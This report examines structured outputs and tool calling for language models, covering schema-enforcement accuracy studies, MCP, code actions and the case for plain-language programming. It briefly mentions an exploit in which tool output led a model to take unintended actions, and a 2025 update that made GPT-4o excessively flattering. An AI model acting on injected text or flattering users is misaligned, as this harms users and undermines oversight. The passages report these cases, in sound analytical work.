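*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough that they might run on a phone or laptop. Each model received 1,000 problems, first with a prompt asking for JSON and then with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total.

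The 19.7% includes correct answers inside malformed JSON. The share of answers that were both correct and valid was 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it, and the confidence intervals overlap. On simple arithmetic, 32% of answers were correct without enforcement, but only 3% were both correct and valid. Enforcement raised that 3% to 5%. Most of the apparent loss in the average therefore comes from answers that a standard JSON parser would have rejected, although a more forgiving one might have recovered many of them.

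Scoring doesn't explain the whole effect, though. On a task about tracking who holds an object, almost all outputs were already valid without enforcement, yet accuracy fell from 29.0% to 16.5% with it. Qwen2.5-3B, which Ray tested separately, lost 15 points on the same suite even by the strict measure, while SmolLM2-1.7B improved under enforcement.

Ray's calendar test is more striking because every output was valid, with or without schema enforcement. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests such as "Schedule a 30 minute meeting with Leo" into calls with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. It got 91.5% of the calls right when the prompt only asked for JSON, but 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. Of the 104 wrong calls under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration, such as 180 instead of 30 for the meeting with Leo.

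If the mask had been the only difference, this couldn't have happened with greedy decoding, and with sampling it would have been extraordinarily unlikely. So what else changed? The paper doesn't settle it, but there are some clues:

- The appendix prints a single prompt, which asks for JSON and names the tool but none of its arguments. Without enforcement, a small model could hardly have guessed six exact field names, including `start_time` and `duration_minutes`, 200 times in a row. That condition probably had a fuller prompt, and it's unclear whether the enforced condition had the same one.
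- The paper doesn't state in what order the engine required the fields or what spacing it allowed. If the model's own JSON differed in either, the grammar would have rejected outputs that the validator accepted.
- The sampling settings are missing too. Chance alone is a poor explanation for a gap of 43.5 points across 200 requests, but different settings in the two conditions could have contributed.
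- The duration is the only number in the call. That points towards something specific, such as how the engine handled integers or the space before them, more than towards a general loss of reasoning ability.

I think the calendar result is good evidence that a real setup can produce valid calls and still get half of them wrong, but weak evidence that masking was the cause. Wrong meetings are a problem for anyone deploying the system whatever the cause, and measuring prompt-only JSON before enforcing a schema, as Ray advises, would expose the problem either way.

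In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, Matveev (2026) found a similar puzzle in a benchmark of 21 models. The benchmark mainly compared JSON with TOON, a more compact notation, but it also compared plain JSON with JSON mode, using the same prompts at temperature 0. With JSON mode, Hermes 4 405B's first-attempt accuracy fell from 92.5% to 35.0%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rose from 0% to 75%.

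These two extremes are unrepresentative. Averaged over all the models, first-attempt accuracy was about 71% without JSON mode and 70% with it, and most models hardly changed. The benchmark has only four tasks, which each model repeated ten times, so each task accounts for 25 percentage points of a model's score. JSON mode also didn't enforce any field names, so the test provides little evidence about schemas. As in Ray's study, a mask alone shouldn't turn a correct greedy answer into a wrong one. The model might have written something before the JSON that the benchmark ignored, such as a code fence, or the provider's JSON mode might have done more than apply a mask.

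### Correct answers in the wrong format

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion to Nguyen's team, finding that masking causes more of the drop in accuracy than the prompt does. They tested six models on MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems. Describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points, and turning on the mask as well lowered it by roughly another 10 to 28.

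But that comparison counts a correct answer produced without the mask even if the JSON is broken. The paper's main results also include a stricter score that requires valid JSON. The table shows both scores in per cent. It assumes that both tests used the same structural prompt, which the paper's descriptions suggest but don't confirm.

| Model | Prompt only, any correct answer | Prompt only, correct and valid | Mask | Free draft, then mask |
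|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

By the strict score, the mask makes almost no difference or helps slightly, much as Nguyen and colleagues would predict. The large loss appears only in comparison with the first column, so both teams can be right about their own comparison. The mask rarely destroys an answer that was already usable, but it stops the model from writing a correct answer in its own way, and the answer the model gives instead is often wrong.

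The relevant column depends on the application. If a program reads the output directly, the second column shows the realistic alternative to a mask. If the application can add a step to extract the answer from free text, the first column shows roughly what the model can achieve, and a mask from the first token onwards loses much of that.

Reddy and colleagues explain the loss in terms of feasible mass, their name for the $Z_t$ in the proof. When the model would most likely begin with "Okay" but the grammar requires a brace, the allowed tokens have very little probability. The model must then continue from text it would hardly ever have written. They call the total departure from the model's own behaviour the projection tax, and measure it by summing $\log(1/Z_t)$ over each output and averaging over the outputs that masking produces.

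But a high tax doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer. In the meeting example, masking has a tax of 2.07, while rejection sampling, which exactly preserves the model's preferences among valid outputs, scores 1.66 by the same measure. Most of the tax therefore comes from requiring a format that the model wouldn't have chosen.

### Reason first, constrain last

The last column of the table shows Reddy and colleagues' remedy. The model writes an unconstrained draft, which is added to the prompt for a second, constrained pass. In one of their examples, the model must solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ for $x$ in a format with room only for an answer. With an ordinary mask, it answers 27, the intermediate value of $2x-1$. After writing a draft, it correctly answers 14.

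*CRANE* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this kind of failure. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a grammar that permits only a short final answer also limits how much the model can work out first. *CRANE* shows that adding suitable rules to the grammar that allow reasoning before the answer can always preserve the model's abilities. Its decoder, which alternates between unconstrained and constrained generation, gained up to 10 percentage points on tests of symbolic maths and logic.

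This doesn't contradict the no-harm proof, because Nguyen and colleagues hold the reasoning fixed and ask how the mask affects the answer, while *CRANE* considers grammars that leave no room for the reasoning.

The evidence for reasoning first is fairly consistent. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting raised Reddy's strict score from 32.9% to 43.5% on average. Scores rose even on the two sets of numerical maths problems, where the schemas already included a list of steps. In a small local study, Ray found 26.8% accuracy with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that also had a rationale field, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before any constraint applied. Ray's calendar test is not evidence for the method, because its "delayed packaging" condition, which scored 91.5%, only repackaged the outputs of the prompt-only condition.

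The benefit is usually smaller for stronger models. In Reddy's GSM8K results, drafting raised accuracy from 15% to 39% for a 1-billion-parameter model, but only from 86% to 95% for a 14-billion-parameter model. In Nguyen's results for Last Letter, free reasoning beat reasoning inside JSON by 69 points for Llama 3 8B and by 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B, while Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON. All these models are small or medium-sized, and Nguyen's team turned off the thinking mode that some of them have. A current model that reasons at length before its final response already follows the advice, as long as the engine starts enforcing the schema only when the response begins.

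A draft doesn't recover all the lost accuracy either. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 7B got 52.8% with a draft and a mask, compared with 71.2% when any correct answer counted. The two scores may use different methods to match answers, but the conversion to JSON can also introduce errors. Mathematical notation is a plausible cause. In LaTeX, the usual notation for typing formulas, a fraction starts with `\frac`. In a JSON string, `\f` is a valid code for a page break, so a model that doesn't double the backslash produces valid JSON with a damaged answer. The final object can also contradict the reasoning before it, as in the "oya" example, and an application that reads only the object won't detect the contradiction.

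Formatting the answer in a separate pass nearly doubles the number of tokens, according to Nguyen and colleagues, although a smaller model can handle that pass. They recommend letting the model reason freely and then turning on the constraint within the same response, which added fewer than 15 tokens in their experiments.

If the whole response must be JSON, the developer can put a `reasoning` field before the `answer` field. On Anthropic's platform, the `reasoning` field must also be marked as required, because an optional one would come after a required `answer` and the model would answer before explaining.

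Many calls don't need any of this. Copying "30 minutes" and "Leo" into a calendar call takes little reasoning, and Tam's classification results suggest that a short list of permitted answers can help a model when it only has to choose. Reasoning first is more useful when the model has to calculate a value, combine several facts or decide whether to call a tool at all. In the meeting example, a model that first writes "the user hasn't given a time, so I should ask" is much more likely to begin with a question, which the mask won't distort as long as the schema allows questions.

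## Why did formal interfaces return once models could read plain language?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model could already follow most everyday requests in plain English. OpenAI still introduced function calling three months later. Google and Anthropic have since added their own enforced schemas, and a shared protocol now carries tool calls between companies.

The software that models call never stopped requiring formal input, so "return" is slightly misleading. People used to fill in a calendar's fields using a form and a date picker, and now a model can do it for them.

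The fields may have survived for four reasons. The program that receives a call can't interpret English, small error rates build up over many calls, a fixed list of actions lets software control and record what an agent does, and developers may have just kept the formats they already had. All four probably contributed, but the evidence is strongest for the first. The others mostly explain later choices, such as enforcing schemas during generation and writing them in JSON.

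### From "just the JSON" to enforced schemas

Models were calling tools before function calling existed. In ReAct, a prompting method that Yao and colleagues published in 2022, the model wrote lines such as `Search[Colorado orogeny]`, and an ordinary program extracted the command and ran it. This syntax was already a tiny formal language. Developers who wanted JSON instead had to ask for it in the prompt, and Willison (2024) records in notes on an OpenAI developer event that they ended up begging for "Just the JSON please!"

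The providers then built the format into their products step by step:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | OpenAI launches function calling |
| November 2023 | OpenAI adds JSON mode and several calls in one response |
| May 2024 | Google introduces controlled generation, its version of enforced schemas, for Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| August 2024 | OpenAI launches Structured Outputs |
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases the Model Context Protocol |
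| November 2025 | Google supports JSON Schema on all its active Gemini models; Anthropic launches structured outputs as a beta |
| February 2026 | Anthropic makes structured outputs generally available |
| July 2026 | The current version of the Model Context Protocol comes out |

OpenAI first relied on training, fine-tuning its 2023 models both to detect when a request needs a function and to write JSON that fits the function's signature. Five months later, OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) announced JSON mode for developers who wanted JSON without calling a function. It also announced that models could now make several calls at once, so a request such as "open the car window and turn off the A/C" no longer took several exchanges.

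Before Structured Outputs, some developers defined functions only to get structured data. Willison defined functions he never intended to run so that the model would fill in their arguments. Ted Sanders of OpenAI described the awkward result, in which a developer pretends that a report to the user is a function's argument and then pretends that the call succeeded. Structured Outputs removed the need for this by accepting a schema for the response itself.

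Google based Gemini's schemas on OpenAPI 3.0, a standard for documenting web services, as Liu and Koo (2024) described in *Mastering Controlled Generation with Gemini 1.5*. *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced support for JSON Schema itself, including recursive schemas and numerical limits, both of which Anthropic's version lacks. Geng and colleagues' low coverage figures for Gemini predate this change and may no longer hold.

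Anthropic's models could use tools well before November 2025, but there was no guarantee that the arguments would match the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) introduced that guarantee for both tool calls and ordinary responses.

### The Model Context Protocol

Each provider had its own format for tools, so a company that wanted its calendar to work with several assistants had to connect it to each one separately. With 10 assistants and 20 tools, that could mean 200 connections. If everyone adopts the same protocol, 30 implementations are enough, one for each assistant and one for each tool.

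The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the protocol that most of the industry chose. A tool's owner runs a server, and an assistant's developer builds a client that talks to it. The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with tool definitions much like the one for `create_meeting`, and the client passes them to the model. When the model produces a call, the client wraps it in a message. In the format that the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement describes, and leaving out some details, the call for the meeting with Leo would look like this:

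```
Mcp-Name: create_meeting
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_meeting",
            "arguments": {"attendee": "Leo",
                          "start": "2026-10-08T14:00",
                          "duration_minutes": 30}}}
```

The model supplies only the tool name, `create_meeting`, and the arguments. Ordinary software writes everything else. The body follows JSON-RPC 2.0, an older standard for calling functions on another computer, and the lines above it are headers, as in any web request.

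The 28 July 2026 version made the protocol stateless, so a server no longer has to store session data and any copy of it can answer any request. If a tool has to track something between calls, such as a half-finished booking, it returns an identifier that the model passes back as an argument in the next call. The maintainers found that this works better than keeping the state hidden, because the model can read the identifier and pass it from one tool to another.

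The new version also changes how a tool requests missing information. The server can answer a call with `input_required` and a list of questions, and the client then repeats the call with the answers attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to confirm the cost before creating a new project, and to get confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

Tool schemas may now use any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The protocol therefore allows schemas that no major provider fully enforces during generation, so the server still has to validate what it receives.

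In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with Block and OpenAI as a fund under the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls budgets and membership, but the Model Context Protocol (2025) maintainers still control the technical direction. They have scheduled the next version for 30 March 2027.

*MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reports over 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software libraries and 10,000 active servers. By July 2026, monthly downloads were close to half a billion. Download counts overstate the number of users because automated systems download the same library repeatedly, but support from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft suggests the adoption is real.

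### A receiver that can't interpret

The providers mostly justified formal interfaces by the needs of programs that use the model's output. OpenAI said developers were retrying requests until the output had "the formats needed to interoperate with their systems". Liu and Koo described output that fits into existing workflows without further parsing. These are product announcements, so they are better evidence of what customers were asking for than of what made the format necessary.

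The design of function calling is stronger evidence, because only the model's call has to match a schema. The program can reply in a plain sentence, since a model reads the reply. If formality were valuable for its own sake, the reply would probably have to match a schema too.

The same pattern appears within a single response. When Anthropic launched structured outputs, the grammar applied to the final answer but not to the model's thinking, which no program has to parse. Developers also couldn't combine JSON output, which is meant for software, with citations, which insert references between passages of text and are meant mainly for people.

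Putting a second model in front of the calendar to read plain sentences from the first would not make the schema unnecessary. The second model would have to fill in `attendee`, `start` and `duration_minutes` itself, because a conventional program needs the request already interpreted before it can store a record. The schema would only have moved one step further along.

This explains why arguments need types, but not why providers enforced schemas during generation, since the calendar could just reject a malformed call.

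### Errors that build up over many calls

In OpenAI's tests of complicated schemas in 2024, training alone brought the rate of matching outputs to 93%. That sounds high until an agent has to make 20 such calls in a row. If the errors are independent, all 20 calls are well formed with probability

$$0.93^{20} \approx 0.23.$$

More than three in four runs would contain at least one malformed call. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its own feature, warning that one formatting error can cause "cascading failures".

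But the calculation assumes that nobody catches the error. If a validator rejects a malformed call and the model tries once more, both attempts have to fail. The chance of that is $0.07^2$, or about 0.5%, and 20 calls then succeed with probability 0.91. The table applies the same arithmetic to three rates from earlier in this report, which all come from outputs without enforcement:

| Rate of schema-valid outputs | Source of the rate | 20 calls, no retry | 20 calls, one retry each | 100 calls, no retry |
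|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.9% | GPT-5.4 on meeting transcripts | 6% | 71% | about 0% |
| 93% | OpenAI's 2024 model on complicated schemas | 23% | 91% | 0.07% |
| 99.97% | GPT-5.4 on Wikipedia text | 99.4% | nearly 100% | 97% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If the model always fails on 7% of schemas and never on the rest, an agent that calls one tool 20 times gets through without an error 93% of the time, while an agent that calls 20 different tools still does so only 23% of the time. Retrying won't help either agent, because the model will make the same mistake again, but a mask will help if the engine supports the schema.

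When nothing enforced the schema, GPT-5.4 broke it almost never on some material and in about one response in eight on other material. These figures are among the most recent available, but they come from extracting data, not from calling tools. The higher rate may partly reflect the benchmark's length limit. Comparable figures for the strongest models of this autumn are hard to find.

Users can report worse results than benchmarks suggest. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, used Gemini to divide news broadcasts into stories. Its *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* reports that as many as half of the JSON objects were invalid with some prompts, but that the output was nearly flawless with an enforced schema. This is one user's experience with an older model, and the other prompts did better, but it shows that a good benchmark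 score doesn't guarantee good results with a particular prompt.

Anthropic introduced schema enforcement in late 2025, even though its models were by then far better at JSON than those of 2023 and, other things being equal, should have needed it less. One likely reason is that agents were making many more calls. An error rate of 0.03% is negligible for one call, but a run of 1,000 calls would contain at least one error about a quarter of the time.

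So the accumulation of errors explains well why schemas are enforced, but it doesn't explain well why they exist. Without a schema, a program couldn't detect malformed calls in order to retry them. Enforcement also doesn't stop other errors from accumulating. If each of 20 calls has a 2% chance of containing a plausible but wrong value, about a third of runs will contain at least one, with or without a mask.

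### A list of actions that software can control

A company may want an agent to read calendars but never delete anything. If the agent acts through named tools, a program can enforce this by comparing strings, allowing `list_events` and blocking `delete_event`. If the agent sends the calendar's software a sentence such as "tidy up Thursday", something has to interpret the sentence before anyone knows whether it involves a deletion.

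The latest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes such control easier by repeating the tool's name in the `Mcp-Name` header. A gateway, a program between a company's agents and outside servers, can then allow or refuse a call and log which tool the agent called, all without reading the JSON. MCP's maintainers listed audit trails and gateway behaviour among the problems companies had when deploying it.

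Control probably wasn't why function calling caught on, but it seems to explain how the interfaces developed once large companies began to depend on them. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI mentioned an exploit in which text from a tool's output led a model to take unintended actions. It presented this as a risk of connecting models to tools, to be reduced by asking users for confirmation, and not as a reason to describe tools with schemas. Named headers for gateways came three years later.

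A list of tools also gives little control if the tools are too broad. Two of the examples in the 2023 announcement show the difference:

```
get_customers_by_revenue(start_date: string, end_date: string, limit: int)
sql_query(query: string)
```

The first function can only return a list of customers. The second accepts any database query, which could include a command to delete the customer table unless the database itself restricts the agent. The two calls are equally formal, and a gateway that checks only function names would flag neither.

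The Model Context Protocol lets servers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but it treats these labels as hints. Servers write the labels themselves, so a dishonest or careless server can label a destructive tool as harmless.

### Habit

JSON was the obvious choice in 2023 because web services already used it. Developers had libraries for reading it and schemas for describing it, and many could reuse existing definitions. Google's use of OpenAPI and MCP's use of JSON-RPC also built on existing standards. In TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*, MCP contributor Nate Barbettini said the protocol's early design was "heavily inspired" by the Language Server Protocol, which also uses JSON-RPC and connects code editors to tools that analyze code.

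OpenAI then fine-tuned models to write JSON calls, which made them work better than the alternatives and gave other companies a reason to train for them too. This could have happened even if JSON were not especially suitable for language models.

But habit explains only which formal language people chose. In the 1990s, agents using KQML put their messages in nested parentheses because programmers in their field were used to that notation. ReAct used square brackets. The notation has changed, but programs could parse each version by fixed rules.

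### Seven ways to send a request

Several newer interfaces have dropped JSON, at least in part, which helps test the four explanations because they predict different things. If interfaces are formal because a program receives the output, formality should disappear only when a model or a person reads it instead. If the main reason is control, a fixed list of actions should remain whatever language the interface uses. If JSON is only a habit, other notations should work about as well.

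The table compares what crosses each interface in an invented version of the calendar task:

| Interface | Example | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| JSON call | `{"attendee": "Leo", "duration_minutes": 30, …}` | The application |
| Code | `await calendar.create({attendee: "Leo", …})` | A program that runs code |
| Free-text tool | `BOOK Leo 2026-10-08T14:00 30m` | A parser that the developer supplies |
| Natural Language Tools | `create_meeting - YES` | A program that looks for YES |
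| Screen control | `{"action": "left_click", "coordinate": [640, 412]}` | The operating system |
| Instruction file | "Keep Thursday mornings free." | A model |
| Message to another agent | "Can Leo do Thursday at 2?" inside a JSON message | Software, then a model |

### Code instead of JSON calls

Suppose the user wants to move all of Thursday's meetings to Friday. With ordinary function calling, the model requests the list of meetings, reads it, and writes a separate call for each one. If it can write code, a few lines are enough:

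```typescript
const meetings = await calendar.list({ day: "2026-10-08" });
for (const m of meetings) {
  await calendar.move({ id: m.id, day: "2026-10-09" });
}
```

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Xingyao Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea, under the name CodeAct, by comparing Python code with JSON and plain text as the format for actions across 17 models. On tasks that combined several tools, code raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points and needed up to 30% fewer steps. Typical gains were smaller, and the models are now more than two years old.

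Varda and Pai of the internet company Cloudflare made the related argument in *Code Mode* (2025) that models have seen enormous amounts of real code in training but only artificial examples of tool calls. Cloudflare's software therefore converts the tools on an MCP server into a TypeScript library, and the model writes a program that uses it. This is a plausible argument but not a controlled experiment, and Cloudflare sells the service that runs the code.

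Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) focuses more on token use. When an agent uses ordinary calls to copy a long meeting transcript from one service to another, the transcript passes through the model twice, first as a result and then as an argument. Code can move it directly between the services. In Anthropic's example, reading tool definitions only when the agent needs them cuts the input from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. An agent with three small tools would save much less.

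The interface here uses a different formal language and is, if anything, more formal. A program has variables, loops and types, and a misplaced bracket can make the whole program fail. Schemas for results also matter more than before. A model can read "two meetings, at 9 and at 2" and carry on, but the loop above fails unless each meeting has a field called `id`. The receiving-program explanation predicts this, since code now reads a result that a model used to read.

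The success of code as an interface weakens the case for JSON in particular and supports the idea that developers chose it partly out of habit. The training-data argument also supports code over JSON, because the data contain more code than JSON calls.

Software also has to check permissions for each call as the code makes it. A reader can see which action a single JSON call requests, but the number of meetings this program moves depends on what the calendar returns. Cloudflare runs the code in a sandbox without general internet access, so it can reach outside only through the connected tools. Code replaces the JSON calls, but the list of permitted actions remains, as one would expect if companies care about control.

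### Free text and yes-or-no answers

OpenAI added free-text tools, which it calls custom tools, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model still selects a tool by name, but the input can be any text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) gives a practical reason. Text inside JSON needs a backslash before every quotation mark, and line breaks need codes of their own, so a short line of Python such as

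```python
print("Hello, \"Leo\"")
```

becomes

```json
{"code": "print(\"Hello, \\\"Leo\\\"\")"}
```

The odds of a mistake grow over hundreds of lines. Errors accumulate within one call as they do over a long series of calls, but here that is a reason to drop JSON. The effect seems to be modest in practice, because OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about the same on a programming benchmark with either kind of tool.

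Although OpenAI's software treats the text as free-form, it is usually code, a database query or a shell command, and the program that reads it next has its own strict syntax. OpenAI lets developers attach a grammar for that syntax, so the decoder can enforce it without a JSON wrapper. The formal constraint then applies to the contents instead of the wrapper, which again suggests that the receiving program is the reason for it.

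Despite its name, *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) still used a fixed format. The model went through a list of tools and wrote YES or NO after each, and a simple program ran the tools marked YES. Across ten models and 6,400 trials in simulated customer service and mental health support, accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured tool calls to 87.5% with this format.

This is a large gain, but the format may not have caused it. The method makes the model consider every tool explicitly and separates the choice of tool from the reply to the user, and either change could also help a model that writes JSON. The tools took no arguments, so the study didn't test whether models can fill in values such as dates or names. The interface is also still a formal language, with a smaller vocabulary than JSON, because a program has to find the tool's name and one of two permitted words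 in output such as `create_meeting - YES`. Like CodeAct, the study is better evidence against JSON than against formal interfaces in general.

### Agents that use the screen

Some agents look at screenshots and operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard, as Anthropic's models have been able to do since October 2024. These agents need no tool definition for the calendar because they click the same buttons that people use.

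Models that operate a computer through its screen still produce structured output. An action such as a click has a type and a pair of coordinates, and software carries it out exactly. But the schema now describes low-level actions and contains almost none of the task's meaning. Whether a click at (640, 412) sends an invitation or cancels a meeting depends on what is on the screen. Because any point on the screen is a valid coordinate, the schema can prevent very few mistakes.

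When an agent operates software through the screen, control suffers most. A gateway can block calls to `delete_event`, but it can't block clicks that delete an event unless it interprets the screen too. Developers accept this because much software has no interface for programs, or none that the user may access. Screen-operating agents are hard to explain if control is the main reason for formal interfaces. They better fit the explanation that the receiving program requires formal input, since the operating system still gets its instructions in the only form it accepts.

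### Files and messages for other models

Instructions written for a model have mostly stayed in plain language. The clearest example is AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents working on a software project, such as which tests to run before finishing. It uses Markdown, a light notation for headings and lists, and has no required fields. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) made it a founding project alongside MCP, a strict protocol for calling tools. MCP itself lets a server supply instructions in prose, much like a user manual for the model.

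AGENTS.md has almost no formal structure, even though its reader is a model. If developers used schemas out of habit, we would expect AGENTS.md to have one too. Control is also mostly lost, in a way, because a program can't enforce a sentence such as "never edit the payment code". Projects that need a firm guarantee have to restrict access to the files by other means.

The receiving-program explanation is harder to apply to messages between agents, because both ends are language models and plain text should be enough. Google still recommends structured outputs so that one agent's output can become another's "formatted input". Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, also uses JSON. According to AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026), an A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON document that lists what it can do, what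 input it accepts and where to reach it. Another agent can then give it a task and receive updates on the task's status.

Formal interfaces returned mostly because conventional software still has to process part of each message. An agent is a model surrounded by ordinary programs that find the agent's address, deliver the message, and record whether the task is finished. These programs need the information in fixed fields. The request itself can be a sentence, which the receiving agent interprets much as it would interpret a request from a person.

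That doesn't fully explain pipelines in which one model fills in a form and the next model reads it. A required field can be useful even when that next model could interpret a paragraph, because it makes an omission visible. People give each other forms for the same reason. A billing agent can interpret "please refund the customer for the late order" but may still need the order number.

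## When does plain language stop being an adequate specification?

Programs need formal input, but if models can write all of it, people might stop using formal languages, much as most programmers stopped writing machine code. Several prominent people in the industry have predicted something like this. The classic objection dates from 1978, and a theorem from July 2026 is an attempt to establish when plain language stops being an adequate specification.

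### English as a programming language

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI development at Tesla, once joked that "the hottest new programming language is English". In June 2025 he gave a talk based on the joke. His summary, which Conffab's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) reproduces, describes language models as a new kind of computer that people program in English. In what he calls Software 1.0, people write code, in Software 2.0 they train a neural network, and in Software 3.0 they write a prompt. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises a later version of the idea, in which the model is the interpreter and the text it is given is the program.

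Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further that same month. According to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's CEO Says It No Longer Matters If You Never Learned to Code*, he told a London audience that the new programming language is called "human", and that everybody knows it, while few people know C++ or Python.

The most developed version comes from *The New Code*, by Sean Grove of OpenAI (2025). Grove guessed that code makes up only 10% to 20% of the value programmers produce, and the rest is communication about what to build and why. He called code a "lossy projection" of a specification. For example, a program may send a reminder one day before each meeting without recording why one day was chosen. A good written specification would include the reason, and a model could turn that specification into documentation or a program in any language. Grove compared keeping the generated code and throwing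 away the prompt to storing a binary and shredding its source.

The argument for specifying software in plain language is serious. Programming languages exist because machines couldn't interpret anything else, and now they can. Prose can state purposes that code leaves out, and lawyers, managers and customers can read it. Code would still run underneath, but people would rarely need to look at it.

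Karpathy doesn't claim that code will disappear. According to Wang's *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (2025), he expected much existing software to be rewritten, but his slides showed all three kinds of software side by side. duncan.dev's *Karpathy on Software 3.0 and LLMs as "people spirits"* concludes from the talk that people will need to be good at all three.

The comparison with a compiler is the weak point. A programming language's definition fixes what a program does, so two correct compilers should give it the same behaviour. Two models given the same prose can write programs that differ wherever the prose leaves something open. If a calendar's specification doesn't mention double bookings, for example, the old program may have rejected them, while a newly generated one moves the earlier meeting.

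Grove's main example also needs more than prose. OpenAI's Model Spec is a set of text files that describe, in ordinary English, how the company wants its models to behave. Because some nuances are hard to put into words, each clause has an identifier that leads to a file of difficult test prompts, and a model can grade responses against the clause. Grove also imagines tools that flag ambiguous wording and contradictions between departments. The identifiers and tests give the document some of the features of code, but a model's grade is still a judgement. In 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The Model Spec already had a section against this, which didn't prevent the behaviour but, by Grove's account, helped people identify it as a bug.

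### Dijkstra's objection

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in natural language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978). He worried that people would write nonsense without anyone noticing. Jin (2025), in *FASTRIC*, summarises his objection as being about ambiguity, which Dijkstra's note never mentions.

Early programmers wrote machine code, which has so little redundancy that a small mistake often produced another program the machine would run. Higher-level languages turned many of these mistakes into error messages. Dijkstra thought catching such mistakes was the great virtue of formal notation, whose few simple rules he called "an amazingly effective tool for ruling out all sorts of nonsense". He argued that ordinary language feels natural largely because people can use it to say things whose nonsense isn't obvious.

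"Book Leo from 3 to 2 on Thursday" is a grammatical English sentence, but the `create_meeting` tool can't express it. The tool takes a start time and one of four durations, so no meeting can end before it begins. A tool with two unconstrained strings called `start` and `end` would accept it, because formal notation rules out only the errors its designer thought to exclude.

Dijkstra also questioned whether plain language would save work, as its supporters assumed it would if machines did more of the interpreting. He replied that communicating across an interface is itself work, and that a bad interface can increase the work on both sides. He added that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, while the symbols of Descartes and Leibniz let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. This historical argument is too sweeping to prove much, since a great deal else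 changed between Euclid and Leibniz.

Some of Dijkstra's argument now looks wrong. He suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to use as to make, yet millions of people use them without training. These machines can also catch some nonsense. If asked to schedule a meeting from 3 to 2, a current model would probably question the times.

Another of his guesses looks more accurate. He thought that if computing had begun with ordinary language, computer scientists would have spent their time working their way back to a formal system. Developers who got access to capable English-speaking models were soon prompting them for JSON. However, they already had programs that needed JSON, so this is only limited evidence of what would have happened without formal languages.

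Plain language is often good enough. A request for a birthday poem, for example, doesn't need formal notation. But Dijkstra's argument gives no way to tell which requests do.

### Two kinds of omission

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, try to identify when plain language stops being an adequate specification. They begin by noting that ordinary language is efficient because speakers leave most things out. They call an omission pragmatic underspecification when the speaker has a preference and expects the listener to infer it, so a wrong guess is a failure. With indifferent underspecification, the speaker doesn't mind how the detail is filled in, so no choice can be wrong.

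Consider "Set up a 30-minute meeting with Leo on Thursday at 2":

| What the user leaves out | What the user wants | Type of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Morning or afternoon | The afternoon | Inferred, with a clear intention |
| The title of the invitation | Whatever a sensible assistant would write | Inferred, with the choice delegated |
| Whether to add a video link | A link, as the user realises on Thursday | Inferred, with a preference the user hadn't yet noticed |
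| The colour of the calendar entry | Any colour | Indifferent |

The sentence itself doesn't distinguish these cases. The model has to work out which omissions matter, and people don't always know in advance themselves.

Translating the sentence into a formal language can force a choice and leave no sign that one was made. Wagner and colleagues compare this to translation between human languages. An English speaker can describe a nurse without mentioning gender, but a translator into a language with grammatical gender has to pick a gender or add an explanation. A required field forces a choice in the same way. Once the model has filled in `order_by` in the orders tool, the call looks exactly like one from a user who cared about the sort order.

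### The crossover theorem

The theorem compares the lengths, in bits, of two descriptions of the same task, one in plain language and one in a formal language. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

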